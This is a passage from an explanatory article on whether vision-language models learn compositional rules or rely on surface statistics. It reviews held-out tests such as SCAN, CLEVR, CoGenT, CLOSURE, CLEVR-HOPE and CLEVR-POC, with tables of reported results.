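# Do vision-language models learn compositional rules or memorise surface statistics?

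## Rules, surface statistics and held-out tests

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. They learn from very large collections of images with accompanying text, most of it from the web.

A VLM may give the right answer for either of two broad reasons. It may have learned how colours, shapes, positions and relations combine, in which case it should handle a purple banana as well as a yellow one. Or it may have learned which things usually occur together, and answer "yellow" because nearly every banana in its training images was yellow. The link between bananas and yellow is one example of a surface statistic, a regularity in the training data that can predict answers without the intended rule.

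Compositional rules and surface statistics lead to the same answer on most photographs, so accuracy alone does not show which a model relies on. Researchers therefore test models on material deliberately held out of training. These held-out tests usually measure compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the simple example of a model that is trained on blue rectangles and green triangles and must then handle blue triangles.

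### Models that match and models that generate

The best-known matching models are the CLIP family, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers, a vector f(x), and the other turns a caption t into a vector g(t) of the same length. The score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

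The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N mismatched pairs score low. CLIP doesn't generate text, so to use it as a classifier, a person writes candidate captions, such as "a red cube" and "a blue cube", and picks the one with the highest score. With k candidates, random guessing has a 1 in k chance of being correct.

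In a generating model, an image network turns the picture into a series of vectors, which a language model receives along with the vectors for the words of the question. The language model then builds an answer by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Errors are harder to trace in this design because the image network may have lost the relevant property, or the language model may have made poor use of it. The language model has also learned surface statistics from text. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention networks that produce plausible captions without using the image.

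### Why the images are synthetic

Nobody can say with confidence which combinations a web-scale collection of photographs contains, or how often. If a model correctly describes a blue banana, it may have combined "blue" with "banana", or the collection may have included a few hundred blue bananas. Synthetic images remove this doubt because the experimenter controls what they contain. A program lists objects, each with a colour, shape, size and position, and renders the scene from that list, as in CLEVR, a widely used dataset of simple solids on a plain background. The experimenter then knows the correct answer to every question, and can decide how often each property occurs and leave out a chosen combination entirely.

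The program can also enforce constraints, which are conditions that every scene of a given kind must satisfy, such as "all objects in this region are cubes or cylinders". An environment is a set of constraints together with all the scenes that satisfy them.

In research on text, natural data had already made it hard to tell whether models learn compositional rules. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that a model may fail because the data did too little to favour the compositional solution, or succeed through memorisation and rough heuristics. So they used an artificial language whose rules have no exceptions. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, compares such training sets to studies in which biologists control everything an animal encounters as it grows up.

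The comparison is fully valid only for a network trained from scratch. Most VLM experiments start with a model already trained on web images, so the experimenter controls only the last stage of training. A combination that is absent from the synthetic scenes can still have appeared many times in the web images.

### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose every image shows one red or blue object, either a cube or a sphere, and the task is to name its colour. The training images include red spheres, blue spheres and red cubes, but no blue cubes.

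| Object | In training? | Rule: name the colour | Shortcut: "red" for every cube, otherwise name the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | Yes | red | red |
| Blue sphere | Yes | blue | blue |
| Red cube | Yes | red | red |
| Blue cube | No | blue | red |

The right-hand column describes a shortcut, which uses surface statistics to reach correct answers and fails once those statistics change. The statistic here is that every cube in training was red.

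Researchers normally set aside a random sample of the examples for testing. The test images are new, but they come from the same distribution as the training images, so they contain no blue cubes either, and the rule and the shortcut both score 100%. If blue cubes make up a share p of the test, the rule scores 1 and the shortcut scores 1 − p. Even if one test image in a hundred were a blue cube, the shortcut would still reach 99%, and the gap would be easy to overlook. On a test made up only of blue cubes, the rule scores 100% and the shortcut scores 0%. Researchers therefore report seen accuracy, on combinations that occurred in training, separately from unseen accuracy, on combinations that did not. Guessing at random between "red" and "blue" gets 50%, so unseen accuracy far below that suggests that the model has learned a specific wrong pattern.

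A single held-out test rules out some shortcuts but not others. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved elsewhere. A test that varied only the size of the objects would have ruled out pixel-counting but missed the location shortcut.

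The shortcut is consistent with all three training combinations, and is wrong only because people have a particular rule in mind. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a general version of this point for scenes with varying objects and relations. For any process that generates such scenes, there is another that matches it on all the arrangements in the data but differs on an unseen one. In their example, a car brakes if any of the traffic signals controlling it shows "walk". An alternative mechanism replaces this "or" with "exclusive or". The two mechanisms produce identical data as long as each car is controlled by at most one signal. If a car is controlled by two signals that both show "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under "or" and 0.2 under "exclusive or" (drivers in the example sometimes err).

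So data alone cannot determine the fourth combination. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A held-out test measures the combined effect of the data and this bias.

### What can be held out

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. The blue cube is an example of one kind. Experiments on VLMs use several kinds, which test different abilities.

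| Held out | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of properties | No blue cubes in training, only blue cubes in the test | Handling colour independently of shape |
| A form of question | Training asks for colours and for counts; the test asks how many objects share a colour | Putting familiar steps together in a new order |
| A set of constraints | Training scenes allow only cubes in the left region; test scenes allow only spheres there | Applying the conditions now in force, against old habits |
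| A whole rule | Training puzzles involve rotation and recolouring; the test involves reflection | Working out or following a rule with no practice on it |
| An image style | Rendered solids in training, drawings in the test | Recognising the same properties under a new appearance |
| A larger size | Up to six objects in training, ten in the test | Repeating a known step more often than before |

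A low score means something different in each row. A model that fails on drawings may have learned the rule but misread the shapes. With new constraints, the old surface statistics point to the wrong answer. Memorisation helps least with a new rule, but success there still depends on how close the rule is to those in training, and there is no agreed measure of closeness.

Hupkes and colleagues sorted the tests for text in a similar way. Two of their five tests, new combinations of known parts and sequences longer than any in training, match rows above. A third replaces a word with a synonym and checks that the output stays the same. A fourth compares how a model treats a phrase on its own and inside a larger expression. The fifth plants exceptions in the training data and checks whether the model at first applies the general rule to them anyway, like a child who says "goed" for "went". That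 error is evidence of a learned rule, because someone who had only memorised past tenses would have no reason to make it.

### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

The question is older than VLMs. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, observed that human abilities come in clusters. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and expected it well beyond language. They thought it would be odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. If thoughts consist of symbols in a structure, systematicity follows, because whatever can build one arrangement has the parts to build the other. They argued that a neural network could have one ability without the other, and so doesn't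 explain why people always have both. They allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, but *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts that they thought the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that a compositional set of symbols does not guarantee systematic behaviour either. His example, according to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was an imagined machine that computes over symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that one can contrive a symbol system with gaps in its systematicity, but argue that this requires an extra stipulation, whereas a network can have such gaps by default.

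For three decades the experiments gave mixed results. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, then built a test that many others adopted. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in a small artificial English, each paired with an action sequence, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and varied only which commands they held out for testing.

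| Split | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All compound commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All compound commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two splits, the networks learned one command only in isolation and every other command both alone and in compounds. A person who knew the rules would find the two tasks equally easy, but the networks scored 90.3% when the isolated command was "turn left" and 1.2% when it was "jump". Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the training outputs, where the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump".

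*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reported considerable generalisation in recurrent networks alongside the failures. Millière recounts that many models built on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, have since reached strong accuracy on datasets of this kind. The gains came from changes to the architecture, more varied training examples, and meta-learning, which trains a network on many small related tasks instead of one large one. Gains from more varied examples call for some caution, because the added examples can restore part of what the split removed from the training data.

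### Between a rule and a memory

"Rule" and "memory" are the two ends of a range, and most trained networks fall between them. In Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments, adding 8 different compound commands with "jump" to the training set brought accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%. Accuracy was 77.8% with 16 added commands and 88.4% with 32. These results fit neither extreme, because a learner with the full rule would need none of the added examples and a pure memoriser would gain nothing from them on new commands.

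Some networks learn a rule that holds only over part of its proper range. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a transformer trained by meta-learning on many tiny artificial languages, and presented it as an answer to the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that model with words meaning "repeat n times". It had been trained on rules that produce 2 to 8 symbols, and it could learn to repeat something 2 to 8 times, but not once or 9 times. Within that range, accuracy fell as outputs grew longer and the rules producing them became rarer in training. When the researchers retrained the model without rules of length 4, it became unreliable at 4, even though lengths 3 and 5 were still in the training data. This looks more like a set of separate habits, each about as strong as its frequency in training, than a general notion of repetition. Frequency does not fully explain the results, though,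 because a version trained on equal numbers of rules of each length struggled to generalise at all.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, found a way to put a number on a learner's place in the range. They contrast a rule learner, which uses as few features as the task needs, with an exemplar learner, which judges a new case by its overall resemblance to stored examples. In terms of the cubes and spheres, their method trains the same kind of model twice. One run uses only red and blue spheres. The other adds red cubes. Both end with the blue cube, and the measure is

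exemplar bias = accuracy after spheres only − accuracy after spheres and red cubes

The difference is zero for a rule learner, because the rule "name the colour" already covers the red cubes. An exemplar learner gets worse, because the blue cube now resembles the blue sphere in colour and the red cube in shape, and these resemblances cancel out.

Standard networks leaned towards exemplars. A text network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative scored 84% on the held-out combination when no training review contained the word "film", and 30.1% when "film" appeared in reviews of one kind only. A network trained to recognise men in photographs of faces classified 60.2% of blond men correctly. The figure rose to 75.1% when Dasgupta and colleagues removed all the non-male blond faces from the training data, even though those faces fitted the correct rule. The strength of the correlation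 between the two features does not explain the loss by itself, because the loss disappeared in a control with the same correlation but all four combinations present in training.

How much a network relies on rules rather than resemblance can also depend on whether it learned the information in training or was given it in the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) gave transformers a version of the same three-of-four test. When they had learned the three combinations during training, they treated the fourth entirely by rule. When the three appeared only in the prompt, they treated it entirely by resemblance, unless earlier training had included sequences that required rules. Fine-tuning a VLM and showing it a few examples in the prompt may therefore give opposite results on the same design.

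Even a clear test result measures performance, which may differ from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Linguists use this distinction for people, whose tiredness or limited memory can hide what they know, and Millière discusses how far it applies to language models. In one set of experiments, transformers scored below chance on sentences with long nested clauses, but the human subjects had received training and feedback on the task and the models had not. When another researcher gave a different, larger model a few worked examples in its prompt, it did better than the humans. It is as easy to overestimate competence as to underestimate it, because a high score may come from a shortcut that nobody thought to control for.

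Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four handles the language perfectly without containing any rule. Testing on a held-out fourth sentence rules out this kind of memorisation, provided the experimenter is sure that the sentence was not in the training data.

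## CLEVR questions about unseen combinations

Much of the research on unseen combinations in images uses the CLEVR dataset or a variant of it. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) aimed to create picture questions that a model could not answer from surface statistics alone. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it.

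### How CLEVR builds scenes and questions

A CLEVR scene contains between three and ten objects. Each object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), two sizes (large or small), two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, so there are 96 kinds of object. A generator picks the properties and positions at random and stores them as a list. Spatial words have exact definitions. For example, one object is "behind" another if it is further along the direction the camera points.

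Every question has a program that runs on the stored list. The program for "How many red things are there?" is

count(filter_color(red, scene()))

Here scene() returns all the objects, filter_color keeps the red ones, and count returns how many are left. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" finds the cylinder, collects everything behind it, keeps the cubes, checks that exactly one remains, and returns its colour. Running the program produces the correct answer, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The programs come from 90 templates, each with about four English wordings. Filling in the templates with different colours, shapes and relations yielded about a million questions on 100,000 images.

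The generator also rejects many questions. It rejects one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" if there are several such cubes, because the phrase is ambiguous, or if the scene has only one cube, because a model could ignore the sphere. Within each template, the generator discards questions until the possible answers are about equally common. To check this, Johnson and colleagues trained a network on the questions without the images. It got about 12.5% of colour questions right, no better than guessing among eight colours. On questions about whether something exists, it did better than guessing (60% compared with 50%), perhaps because questions with long descriptions such as "large red cube" more often have the answer "no".

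The images still allowed some shortcuts. A model can find the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere without comparing their positions if only one purple cube is in the front half of the picture. When Johnson and colleagues left out the questions that could be answered with this shortcut, their best model did significantly worse on questions about an object's properties. Apparently, it had relied on where things were in the picture and had not learned what "in front of" means.

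Online workers answered 92.6% of a sample of CLEVR questions correctly, and by 2019 several models scored 97% to 99%. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) asked whether these models were reasoning or relying on unintended cues. They built a program that tries to mislead models by altering a scene without changing the correct answer, and it led models to change their answers. In a smaller simulation, models needed more extra training data as the task became more complex.

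### CoGenT: new colours for cubes and cylinders

The ordinary CLEVR test uses the same 96 kinds of object as the training set, so it contains no unseen combinations of properties. Johnson and colleagues therefore made a second version of the dataset, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), which has two conditions.

| Shape | Colours in condition A | Colours in condition B |
|---|---|---|
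| Cubes | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| Spheres | all eight | all eight |

Researchers train models on condition A and test them on both conditions. Condition A contains 16 of the 24 colour-shape pairs, and the other eight appear only in condition B. The spheres serve as a control and also give a model some evidence that colour doesn't depend on shape.

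The best model in 2016 used attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, it scored 85% in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. On the material of cubes and cylinders, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models showed no drop. Johnson and colleagues explain that training had included metal cubes and red metal objects, which was enough for the models to identify the material of a red metal cube.

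In condition B, a model that named only colours it had seen on each shape would score 0% on the colours of cubes and cylinders, and random guessing would score 12.5%. The tested model scored 51%, so its recognition of colour was partly independent of shape.

In 2017 researchers tried a new kind of model on the test, the neural module network. It translates a question into a program, keeps a small trained network (a module) for each function in the program, and connects the modules in the program's order. Its developers trained it on condition A, tested it, and fine-tuned it on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images from condition B. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for this model and two simpler ones.

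| Model | After A: test on A | After A: test on B | After fine-tuning on B: test on A | After fine-tuning on B: test on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 55.2 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| Image and question, with attention | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Neural module network | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the module network's score on the new condition to 92.7% but lowered its score on the old one, condition A, to 76.1%, close to its initial score on the new condition. The model had largely replaced one set of associations between colour and shape with another. Some of this may be ordinary forgetting, which training on both conditions at once would probably reduce. But a model that recognised red in the same way on every shape would have had little to relearn. In condition A, cubes are never red, so a module for "red" can also check that the object isn't a cube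 without becoming less accurate.

The text-only model also lost four points between the conditions, so a small part of every drop must come from changes in how often each answer is correct. But the overall scores include many questions that the swap barely affects, such as those about spheres, so they understate the loss on the new combinations.

Later models closed the remaining gap much faster on condition A than on condition B. In *NeSyCoCo*, Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2025) report that MDETR, a transformer trained end to end (as a single network from input to answer), scored 99.7% on condition A and 76.2% on condition B. They compare it with two neuro-symbolic systems, in which neural networks turn images and text into symbols and a logical program draws the conclusions. The earlier one, LEFT, scored 99.5% and 76.2%. Their own, NeSyCoCo, scored 99.6% and 78.8%, the best condition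 B result in the comparison. The score on condition B rose by about five points in the eight years after the first module network.

Kamali and colleagues see their result as support for the view that neuro-symbolic systems generalise better. CoGenT provides little evidence for this, since LEFT and MDETR are level on condition B. A program should also help little here, because the questions in condition B have the same form as those in condition A and are no harder to translate into programs. The difficulty lies in deciding whether a particular object is red, and in all three systems a neural network makes that decision. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, similarly reports that supervision with programs, training that separates the properties, and targeted extra examples all reduced failures on CoGenT without eliminating them.

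In *Can you even tell left from right?*, Venkataraman, Rao and colleagues argue that CoGenT separates training and test too weakly. They counted the pairs of objects in each test scene that had also appeared together in a training scene, and found an average of 20.89 per test scene, each of which occurred about 318,000 times in training. They argue that this familiarity makes questions easier and hides how well a model generalises. A model that has seen cubes and cylinders together hundreds of thousands of times may know what "left of" looks like for those shapes without having a general idea of it.

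However, the count appears to be based on shape alone. A scene with three to ten objects has about 20 pairs on average, so practically every pair in the test counted as familiar. That would be impossible if pairs also had to match in colour, because condition A has no red cubes and so no pairs that include one. The objection is a good reason not to use CoGenT to test spatial relations, but it does little to weaken the test of colour and shape.

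Venkataraman and colleagues built an alternative called UOUC from 528 models of *Dungeons and Dragons* characters, which they sorted into 380 classes and then ten groups. All the objects in a training scene come from the same group, while each object in a test scene comes from a different group, so no pair of classes appears in both. Models that did well on CLEVR did poorly on UOUC, but UOUC also has far more kinds of object to recognise, and some of its questions require memorised facts about the characters.

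### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new questions

Whereas CoGenT changes only the images, *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps the CLEVR images and uses new questions. These recombine phrases from the CLEVR training set in ways that never occur there.

CLEVR questions pick out some objects by position, as in "the cube left of the sphere", and others by a matching property, as in "the cube that is the same size as the sphere". Position phrases appear in many contexts, but matching phrases appear in only a few. For instance, CLEVR never uses a matching phrase in a question that compares two objects, and never joins one to another phrase with "and" or "or". Starting from this gap, Bahdanau and colleagues found seven places where a matching phrase could replace a position phrase, and wrote 3,600 test questions for each. A person who understands both kinds of phrase would hardly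 notice the substitution.

They tested several designs. FiLM and MAC are end-to-end networks in which the question controls how the network processes the image. NS-VQA is a neuro-symbolic system that translates the question into a program and then executes it exactly. Tensor-NMN is the 2017 neural module network, and Vector-NMN is a new version by Bahdanau and colleagues. For the two module networks, the table gives accuracy when the experimenters supplied the correct program, so translation errors do not affect the results. All figures are percentages.

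| What is new in the question | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor-NMN, correct program | Vector-NMN, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A position phrase inside a match | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| A match inside a position phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| A match in a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| A match in a comparison that also has a position | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
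| A position "and" a match | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| A plain description "or" a match | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| A position "or" a match | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

For comparison, the models scored between 90% and 100% on the most similar questions from CLEVR itself, except that FiLM scored 75% on the baseline for the last row.

NS-VQA scored 100% on ordinary CLEVR questions but 33.3% on those with "and". Its program generator was the only part that was trained, so the errors must come from translating questions into programs. A system that executes rules flawlessly can still fail if a network supplies the wrong rules. The results also varied greatly between training runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of 28 points on questions that join a plain description and a match with "or". Different runs evidently learned different rules that fitted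 the CLEVR questions equally well.

Tensor-NMN's failure is more surprising, because module networks are designed so that their parts can be rearranged, and here the model was given the correct arrangement. It still fell below its CLEVR baseline on six of the seven tests, with accuracy on one dropping from 94.4% to 44.8%, so its modules had not learned functions that work in any order.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the large three-dimensional arrays of numbers that modules pass to one another. These arrays can hold a lot of incidental detail, and a module may come to depend on details that its usual neighbours in training supply. In Vector-NMN, each module instead passes on a much shorter list of numbers, made by keeping only the highest value of each feature across the image. Vector-NMN matched its baseline on every test except the one with "and", where it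 scored 86.3% against 98.1%. It also differs from the older design in giving every module access to the image and in sharing weights between modules. Control versions with these changes but without the compression did worse, so the compression seems to be the main cause of the improvement.

These results contrast with those of an earlier study, *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, 2019), which found that modular models generalised much more systematically than others if their modules were connected in a suitable layout. Tensor-NMN generalised perfectly with a tree-shaped layout. The study's questions had the simple form "Is there an X R of Y?", where R is a spatial relation, and most pairs of X and Y were absent from training. *CLOSURE* leaves open why the results differ. At a minimum, success with new pairs of objects in a fixed form of question doesn't guarantee success with new forms.

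Bahdanau and colleagues then added 36 examples of each new kind of question to the training set, 252 in all. When given the programs for these examples, NS-VQA reached 100% on every test. When it had to find the programs by trial and error, it reached at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on the one with "and", because its search almost never tried the right program. MAC, an end-to-end network that needs no programs, improved on six tests and stayed at 99% on the seventh, but it reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two with comparisons. NS-VQA either found the rule or missed it, while MAC made partial progress, as Lake and Baroni's networks had when they received a few more compound commands with "jump".

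### CLEVR-HOPE: more data or more varied data

CoGenT has a gap in its controls that CLOSURE does not address. The training images in condition A contain no red cubes, but the training questions can still include the words "red cube". The correct answer to "Are there any red cubes?" is always "no" in condition A. It is hard to say which way this affects the results, because a model trained on such questions encounters the combination in words but also learns that it doesn't exist.

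*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLEVR-HOPE, a dataset that leaves the held-out combination out of both the training images and the training questions. It has 29 versions, each without one pair of properties, such as "rubber cylinder". Together they cover all six ways of pairing size, colour, material and shape, whereas CoGenT covers only colour with shape. Each version has a training set of about 560,000 questions and four test sets. Two test sets use ordinary CLEVR scenes and questions, one with the held-out pair and one without it. The other two show a single object and ask only whether it fits a description, for example "Are any rubber cylinders visible?"

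The main measure is

systematicity gap = accuracy on the held-out pair − accuracy on pairs from training

The gap is a model's accuracy on the held-out pair minus its accuracy on the other pairs, so a model that scores 80% on the held-out pair and 95% on the others has a gap of −15 points. A model that composes the two properties perfectly has a gap of zero, even if it makes other mistakes.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mainly tested LXMERT, a 2019 transformer for images and text. They fine-tuned a pretrained copy and trained another from scratch on 25,000, 200,000 or 560,000 questions, three times for each held-out pair. Accuracy on the held-out pairs generally rose with more training questions, but the gap, averaged over all 29 pairs, levelled off at 5 to 6 points. More data of the same kind therefore did not make the models as accurate on new pairs as on old ones.

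The gap was no smaller when the picture contained a single object, levelling off at 6 to 8 points. The models therefore seem to have trouble recognising the pair in the first place. If they had recognised rubber cylinders but lost track of them during long chains of reasoning, the gap would have been much smaller on this simple test than on the ordinary one. Absolute scores on the simple test should be compared with 75%, the score a model would get on a held-out pair by always answering "no". With enough training data, more than 93% of the combinations of model and pair exceeded that score.

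The average also combines pairs with very different results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues define the diversity of a pair as the number of possible combinations of the same type. There are two materials and three shapes, so "rubber cylinder" has a diversity of 2 × 3 = 6.

| Type of pair | Example | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Size and material | large rubber | 4 |
| Material and shape | rubber cylinder | 6 |
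| Size and shape | small cube | 6 |
| Material and colour | rubber cyan | 16 |
| Size and colour | large grey | 16 |
| Colour and shape | red cylinder | 24 |

At a diversity of 6, the gap settled between 7 and 14 points. At 16 or more, it was typically near zero or within one standard deviation of zero. The total number of training questions was the same, so the more diverse types had fewer examples of each combination.

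A weakness of this comparison is that the types with high diversity all involve colour, which may be easier to separate from other properties than material is. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment on colour and shape only, limiting training to 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations. The gap widened as the number of combinations fell, which supports diversity itself as a cause.

The finding also helps to explain why CoGenT is so hard. When only red cylinders are left out of training, the data still include red cubes, red spheres and cylinders in seven other colours. CoGenT's condition A leaves out eight of the 24 colour-shape pairs, in a pattern that a model can learn. The two tests use different models and mixes of questions, so this explanation can only be partial.

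Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that LXMERT uses an object detector pretrained on other images, even when the rest of the model is trained from scratch. The detector may already separate shape from material, and its training images may have included the held-out pairs. They also note that their models were not the strongest available.

### One vector per object

Since diversity is expensive to add to real data, some researchers have looked for image representations that need less of it. Most current image networks divide the picture into small patches and produce a vector for each one. This is called a dense representation, and it may spread information about a single cube over many vectors. An object-centric representation has a few vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to describe one object. A model might recombine a cube's properties more easily if they are all in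 one slot.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (February 2026), Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested this idea on CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, three synthetic worlds with richer images than CLEVR's. CLEVRTex has 192 possible objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. The researchers reserved 20% of these combinations for testing and built training sets from 80%, 40% or 20% of the combinations. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image.

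Their dense representation came from DINOv2, a widely used image network that turns each picture into 256 vectors. They then trained an object-centric counterpart, DINOSAURv2, to reconstruct DINOv2's output from only seven slots. A transformer with either two or five layers received the vectors and the question and chose an answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen objects in CLEVRTex.

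| Share of possible objects in training | Two layers, dense | Two layers, object-centric | Five layers, dense | Five layers, object-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

With the small transformer, slots helped at every level of diversity. With the larger one, the dense representation did better when the training data was varied, and the two performed about equally when it was less varied. Differences in the other two worlds were smaller, from 3.5 points in favour of the dense representation to 1.6 points in favour of slots. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric representations generalise better when data, diversity or computing power is limited. The results support this for small transformers and small computing budgets, where the dense representation needed up to three times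 the computation to outperform slots. With the larger transformer, the advantage of 0.0 to 0.4 points in the hardest condition is too small to be much evidence for it.

Fewer vectors alone do not explain the advantage. When the researchers compressed DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven with a general-purpose layer, accuracy on unseen objects usually fell.

Their control with perfect vision is more informative about whether models learn rules or surface statistics. The transformer received the true properties of every object in the scene instead of an image. It answered nearly all questions about familiar objects correctly. On unseen objects, its accuracy was almost 100% after training on 80% of the possible CLEVRTex objects, but about 80% at best after training on 20%. Since this model could not misread an image, its errors must have come from how it had learned to use the properties, and better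 image networks alone would not have fixed them.

Diversity again mattered more than quantity. Nearly all the models did at least as well on unseen objects when trained on about 16,000 images from the most diverse training set as when trained on 40,000 from the next most diverse. As diversity fell, accuracy on familiar objects rose, because there were fewer of them to learn, while accuracy on unseen objects fell. Choosing a training set by the ordinary test score alone would therefore have meant choosing one that generalised worse. Later experiments on grids of colours and shapes examined the separate effects of diversity and quantity in more detail.

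The design of the image network can matter as much as the data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares many networks on held-out CLEVR combinations. In one setting, a group of networks that all scored 100% on seen combinations ranged from 24.9% to 99.3% on unseen ones. One network had a mean of 66.67% with a standard error of 33.33, which is what two repetitions at 100% and one at 0% would produce. As with NS-VQA on CLOSURE, whether the network learned the intended rule seems to have depended on chance in training.

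### Current vision-language models

Nearly all of these scores come from models trained on the split in question, and most of those models are now old. Researchers still use CoGenT to test such specialised systems. For example, *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) uses it to test a method for separating an object's properties.

A high score in condition B would not be evidence of compositional generalisation in a general-purpose VLM. The model's web training data almost certainly included red cubes, and may well have included CLEVR's own images and questions, which have been public for years. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues warn against using their held-out questions on models that were not trained on the matching training set.

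The published scores of general-purpose models on ordinary CLEVR questions are mostly of historical interest. In *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024), the largest GPT and Gemini models of the time answered roughly 45% to 59% correctly without training on CLEVR. Kamali and colleagues list scores of 45% for LLaVA-NeXT and 57% for OpenFlamingo, two open models, on a set of CLEVR puzzles that require several steps. Such scenes were difficult for the models of 2023 and 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced. The scores also don't measure how much harder unseen combinations were than seen ones.

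A fairer test is to fine-tune a recent open model on images whose combinations the experimenter controls. *KamonBench* (2026) does this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, and synthetic Japanese family crests. A grammar assembles each crest from a container, a motif and a modifier, and some combinations are left out of training. A plain vision transformer did better than Qwen3-VL-4B on all three held-out splits. Most of the models' errors were in identifying the motif, while the container and modifier were usually right. Even on the standard test, Qwen3-VL-4B named the motif correctly only 56% of the time, so much of its difficulty was in recognising the motif at all.

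## Questions about a hidden object in scenes governed by constraints

CLEVR questions are about objects visible in the image. To answer a question about a hidden object, a model has to work out what the object could be from the constraints on the scene. *CLEVR-POC* (Abraham, Alirezaie and De Raedt, 2024) introduces a dataset of such questions. Each question comes with a list of constraints, and changing the list can change the answer even if the image and question stay the same. Surface statistics should therefore be of limited use, as long as the constraints in the test are new to the model.

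### How CLEVR-POC builds its scenes

The scenes contain the usual CLEVR solids, with cones and a medium size added. Each scene has four regions, numbered 0 to 3. Abraham and colleagues wrote 11 constraint templates, which are sentences with blanks for the region, the property and the value. The table shows five of them with the blanks filled in.

| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| Every object in a region has a given value | All objects in region 0 are red |
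| No object in a region has a given value | No object in region 0 is metal |
| A region has exactly N objects with a given value | Region 1 has exactly two small objects |
| At least N pairs across two regions share a property | An object in region 1 has the same shape as one in region 2 |
| Every object in a region has one of two values | All objects in region 1 are yellow or blue |

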